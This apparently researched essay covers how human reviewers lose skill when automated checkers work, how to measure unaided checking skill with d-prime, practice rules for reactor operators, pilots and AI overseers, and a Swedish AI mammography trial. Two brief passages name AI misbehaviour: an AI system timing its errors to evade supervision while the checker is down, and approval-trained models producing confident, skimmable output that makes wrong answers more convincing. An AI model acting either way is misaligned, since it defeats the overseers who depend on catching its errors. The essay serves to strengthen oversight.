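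The better checker leads to less practice because human skill adds less while that checker is working. By the model's formulas, staff as skilled as those in the middle row raise detection from 47% to 72% when they work with the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.6% with the strongest. An organisation with the strongest checker would therefore keep them in practice almost entirely to prepare for breakdowns.

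The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill, pay for all the harm, and choose well by their own standard. Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During breakdowns, though, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other.

An average is a good guide if errors are equally likely at all times. But a faulty software update might disable the checker and introduce bugs on the same day, and an attacker, or an AI system trying to evade supervision, would wait until the checker was down. An organisation that worries about this can set a minimum instead, such as catching at least half of all errors even when the checker is down. In the simulation, this minimum doesn't raise costs with the two weaker checkers and raises them by about 15% with the strongest.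 It protects against errors that coincide with a breakdown, but not against kinds of error that nobody prepared for.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size. In the simulation, the checker is down a fifth of the time and unpractised staff lose 15% of their skill per period, but Gan and Gan don't specify how long a period is. If it is a month, staff lose half their skill in a little over four months, and if it is a year, in a little over four years. The conflicting colonoscopy records from Poland and Japan don't show which is closer.

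The model could also predict the wrong direction of effect for some jobs. In the model, the tool substitutes for expertise, but some tools produce evidence that only an expert can interpret, which could make expertise more valuable. Working with AI may also give people practice, as it seems to have done for the senior patent lawyers in the trial by Autor and colleagues.

### Measuring checking skill

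To set a minimum, a company has to measure unaided checking skill. Counting the errors a reviewer catches isn't enough, because she could catch them all by rejecting everything. Suppose the engineer reviews 200 changes without AI, and 100 of them contain a planted fault. Her hit rate is the share of faulty changes she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes she rejects. The measure that combines them is d-prime:

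d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. If she rejects half of the faulty changes and half of the sound ones, d′ is zero, because she can't tell them apart. If she rejects half of the faulty changes but only 5% of the sound ones,

d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

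To catch 90% of faults with the same 5% of false alarms, she would need

d′ = 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93

This understates how much more skill she needs. Squared d′ values add up when sources of evidence are independent, so Gan and Gan measure skill by the square, which is 2.71 for 50% detection and 8.56 for 90%. In their illustration, people with no training for the task already reach a square of 0.25, so expertise accounts for the remaining 2.46 and 8.31. Detecting 90% therefore takes about 3.4 times as much expertise as detecting 50%, and detecting 99% takes 6.3 times as much as detecting 50%.

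Accepting more false alarms lets a checker catch more errors without any extra skill. If the engineer may reject 20% of sound changes, the expertise she needs for 90% detection falls from 8.31 to 4.26. In the simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker could raise its detection at the start of a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6% in this way. The extra false alarms would cause delays and take up colleagues' time.

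Adding squares also gives a test for automation bias. Suppose the engineer's unaided score is 2.71 and the automated checker scores 6.25 when tested alone on the same changes. If she combines her own judgment with the checker's output well, the two together should score 8.96, which means catching about 91% of faults at 5% false alarms. If they catch only about 80% at the same false-alarm rate, they are doing no better than the checker alone. She may be deferring to it, or her judgment may add no information to its output. Retesting the checker alone on recent work would also show whether it has become less accurate.

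These tests have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, so an engineer who scores 1.645 could be catching anywhere from 31% to 69% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate. Even this test would take the engineer 33 hours at ten minutes per change, so most companies would have to pool results across a team. The results would also cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

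### Skill that has to last until help arrives

A company might plan to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 throughout the breakdown, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or above, it has to start at

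1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

A team that must always catch at least 90% of errors therefore has to start above that rate. Its starting skill must be 8.31 × 1.372 = 11.4, which corresponds to catching about 96%. If skill faded by 15% per period, as in the simulation, the team would have to start at 1.63 times the required level.

The calculation assumes that checking by hand during the breakdown doesn't restore skill. This is probably too pessimistic for experts who are only out of practice, because people usually relearn faster than they first learned. The reserve can also be much smaller, or zero, if the organisation has a second independent tool or can safely wait. A software company can often pause releases for a week, but an emergency department has to keep treating patients.

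### Rules for pilots, reactor operators and AI overseers

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already set minimum amounts of practice. *Conditions of licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Operators who work fewer must complete 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction before returning to normal duty.

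This rule counts time on the job, so an operator can satisfy it in a quarter when nothing goes wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* partly compensates by requiring a written examination and an annual operating test. Operators must also practise events they may never face on the job, including a loss of coolant or electrical power every year and the failure of an automatic control system every two years. They can do this in a simulator.

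These rules come closest to what Gan and Gan recommend, because they combine practice, testing and a supervised return. But the regulation doesn't specify what share of faults an operator must detect or how many false alarms are acceptable. It also doesn't relate the number of shifts to how fast the skill fades.

The rule for US airline pilots measures less. *Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and allows them to be done in an approved simulator. Pilots who have lapsed must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule doesn't require them to fly by hand. A separate rule in the same code, *Pilot qualifications*, is stricter about this and counts only takeoffs and landings that pilots made as "sole manipulator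 of the flight controls". Neither rule covers the thinking skills that the pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator had more trouble with.

Encouraging practice without recording how much of it happens has already caused problems in aviation. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually.

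The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as the law firm DLA Piper summarises it, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand what a system can and can't do, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

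Article 14 covers whether overseers have the means to intervene, and Article 26 covers whether they are suitable for the role. Neither requires overseers to catch a minimum share of errors or to be tested without AI, and neither specifies how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions and training didn't prevent it. DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, but the number of overrides shows little by itself.

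Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed both until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The two articles will probably never cover an engineer who reviews ordinary business software.

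The same regulation weakened a related duty, so companies must now support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission still has to publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to recommend unaided tests with planted errors.

### A trial that reduced human reading

None of these rules helps a hospital decide whether it can manage with fewer checks. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women, whose full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI gave each woman a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist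 read the rest.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and those using AI raised no more false alarms. According to ecancer (2026), interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading workload.

Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some might never have harmed the patient. Cancers that appear between screenings are a useful second measure, since many are aggressive or were missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that dangerous cancers were missed more often with less human checking.

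If the AI in Sweden missed few cancers, this doesn't contradict the English experiment, in which readers with AI overlooked more of the cancers that the AI had missed.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, and the published results don't include a later test of the radiologists without AI. The results therefore support using fewer readers while the AI works, but they don't show how well those readers would cope if it failed. With 44% fewer readings, each radiologist would get much less practice unless the hospital also employed fewer of them, and any remaining practice would be with AI.

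The screening programme could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Once a year, each radiologist could read a set of old mammograms with known outcomes while the AI was off. If the same radiologists also read for the trial's comparison group, changes in their detection rates there from year to year would give an early indication.

### Protecting human judgment or removing it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should give the needs of human overseers as much weight as the AI's capabilities, because "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people start to approve them without looking. As people do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skills they would need to intervene.

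Their most distinctive argument is that if developers train models on approval, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next model will then produce more of these, making problems even harder for reviewers to notice. Nobody has shown this whole cycle in a deployed system, but the experiment by Wen and colleagues supports part of it. In that experiment, training on people's approval made wrong answers more convincing.

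Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and overseers who don't benefit when the AI's work is approved. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They acknowledge that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

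Their general claim goes further than the evidence, which comes partly from self-reports and studies of learners. The records of experienced doctors are mixed. They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents improve too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect that watching an agent will be hard, but it doesn't show that the people watching will lose skills they already have.

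The case for removing people depends on whether they improve the result. Vaccaro and colleagues found across many experiments that when AI alone does better than people alone, giving a person the final say tends to lower accuracy. Gaube and colleagues, who favour oversight, also warn that overseers can introduce errors and biases.

The decision also depends on the cost of catching each error, which rises as the AI improves. Suppose reviewing a change costs $20, the AI gets 97% of changes right, and the engineer catches half of the errors. Reviewing 1,000 changes then costs $20,000 and catches 15 errors, or about $1,300 per error caught. That is cheap if the code moves customers' money and expensive if it formats an internal newsletter. If the AI gets 99.7% right and she still catches half of the errors, the cost rises to about $13,000 per error caught. These figures leave out the cost of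 any correct changes she breaks.

The two positions are partly about different jobs, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when an AI fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The case for removing people is strongest where they fail at the last two. Even if a reviewer adds nothing on ordinary days, someone may still need to take over when the AI fails.

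A company could also take the engineer off routine approvals and keep her in practice separately, by having her spend some of the saved time writing code alone and hunting for planted faults. Gan and Gan recommend some practice outside the AI's routine work, as do Mitchell and colleagues. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. It is unknown whether exercises would preserve an engineer's skill as well as real reviewing does.

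People still disagree about who should decide. In Gan and Gan's simulation, if an organisation using the middle checker pays for all of the harm, it catches 50% of errors when the checker first fails. If the organisation pays for only 30% of the harm, it keeps so little skill that it catches 23%. A company whose customers bear most of the damage therefore has good reason to cut checks that those customers would want it to keep. Liability or a legal minimum for checking could correct this.

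### Six cases

Research on learning is most useful for predicting who will be able to check the work, now or later. It can't show how serious an error would be, so each decision in the table below assumes that errors matter enough to justify some checking. "Direct" means researchers have tested similar people on a similar task. "Extrapolated" means the prediction comes from studies of different people or a different task.

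| Case | What the learning research predicts | Decision | Test that would justify it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learner | He learns from attempts within his reach, and may overrate his grasp of work he has only read | Keep his checking as practice, but have someone else approve the work | Whether he can find planted faults without AI some weeks later | Direct for learning, extrapolated for finding faults |
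| An expert in practice | She keeps her skill with fewer checks if she does them thoroughly and regularly | Reduce | A randomised comparison of full and reduced checking, with an unaided test a year later | Direct for immediate results in mammography, extrapolated for lasting skill |
| An expert out of practice | She is unreliable at first but relearns faster than a beginner | Keep, after a refresher | An unaided test before and after a few days of practice | Extrapolated, mostly from simple memory tasks |
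| An expert on unfamiliar work | She learns much as a beginner does, and experience in her own field may not protect her | Keep, and add a specialist | Planted faults from the new field, compared with her score in her own | Direct for learning less with AI, extrapolated for checking |
| Work beyond anyone present | People learn little from it and tend to judge it by how well it reads | Replace unaided judgment with outside experts, or with evidence that people can assess | Whether the new arrangement beats both people alone and AI alone on cases with known answers | Direct for short factual questions, extrapolated for long projects |
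| Mechanically checkable work | People may not notice what a specification leaves out | Replace line-by-line reading, but keep a person on the specification | Whether reviewers notice planted gaps in specifications | Extrapolated for reading specifications; the proof itself needs no support from psychology |

The engineer could fit several of these rows in one week. On Monday she reviews a payment system she helped to write, on Tuesday a library she hasn't touched for three years, and on Wednesday code in a language she has never used. Her job title is the same on all three days, so a company that assigns reviews by seniority would miss the differences in how well she knows the code. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their field, and give the example of an experienced developer coding in a new language.

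The main danger in having a trainee review changes is that a company will count his approval as a safeguard. If an expert reviews the same change, the company may believe it has two checks when it has only one. The trainee should still record his verdict before he sees the expert's, because this gives him practice and feedback.

A working expert gets better practice from checking a few outputs thoroughly than from skimming them all. If the company picks those outputs at random, her checks also give an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose she reviews 300 of 3,000 changes and finds no serious faults. If she never misses one, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the changes have a serious fault. If she catches only half of the serious faults, that limit rises to 2%. What the company can conclude about all 3,000 changes therefore depends partly on her unaided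 skill.

Random sampling is a poor fit where one missed error could kill someone. A better option in those settings is the Swedish approach, in which at least one person reads every case and a second person reads the riskiest ones. This approach depends on the AI's risk scores being informative, so a hospital should also send some low-risk cases to a second reader to find any that were scored too low.

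An expert who is out of practice shouldn't be the person on call when the AI fails. The reactor operators' 40 supervised hours are a reasonable model for her return, although the number of hours needed for code review is unknown. Her score after a few days of practice matters more than her score on the first morning, unless the company would need her immediately.

When no one at the company can check the work, adding another reviewer with the same gaps won't help much. The company can hire a specialist, have an AI gather evidence without giving a verdict, or wait until results show whether the work was right. If none of these is possible and a mistake would be serious and permanent, it shouldn't use the work yet. If a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse, it may do better to let the AI decide and then check the results.

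When a proof checker such as Lean can verify the work, reading every step is mostly a waste of an expert's time, which is better spent on the specification. The memory experiments suggest, though no one has tested it, that before reading the AI's specification, a reviewer should list what the program must do, then check whether the specification omits anything on her list.
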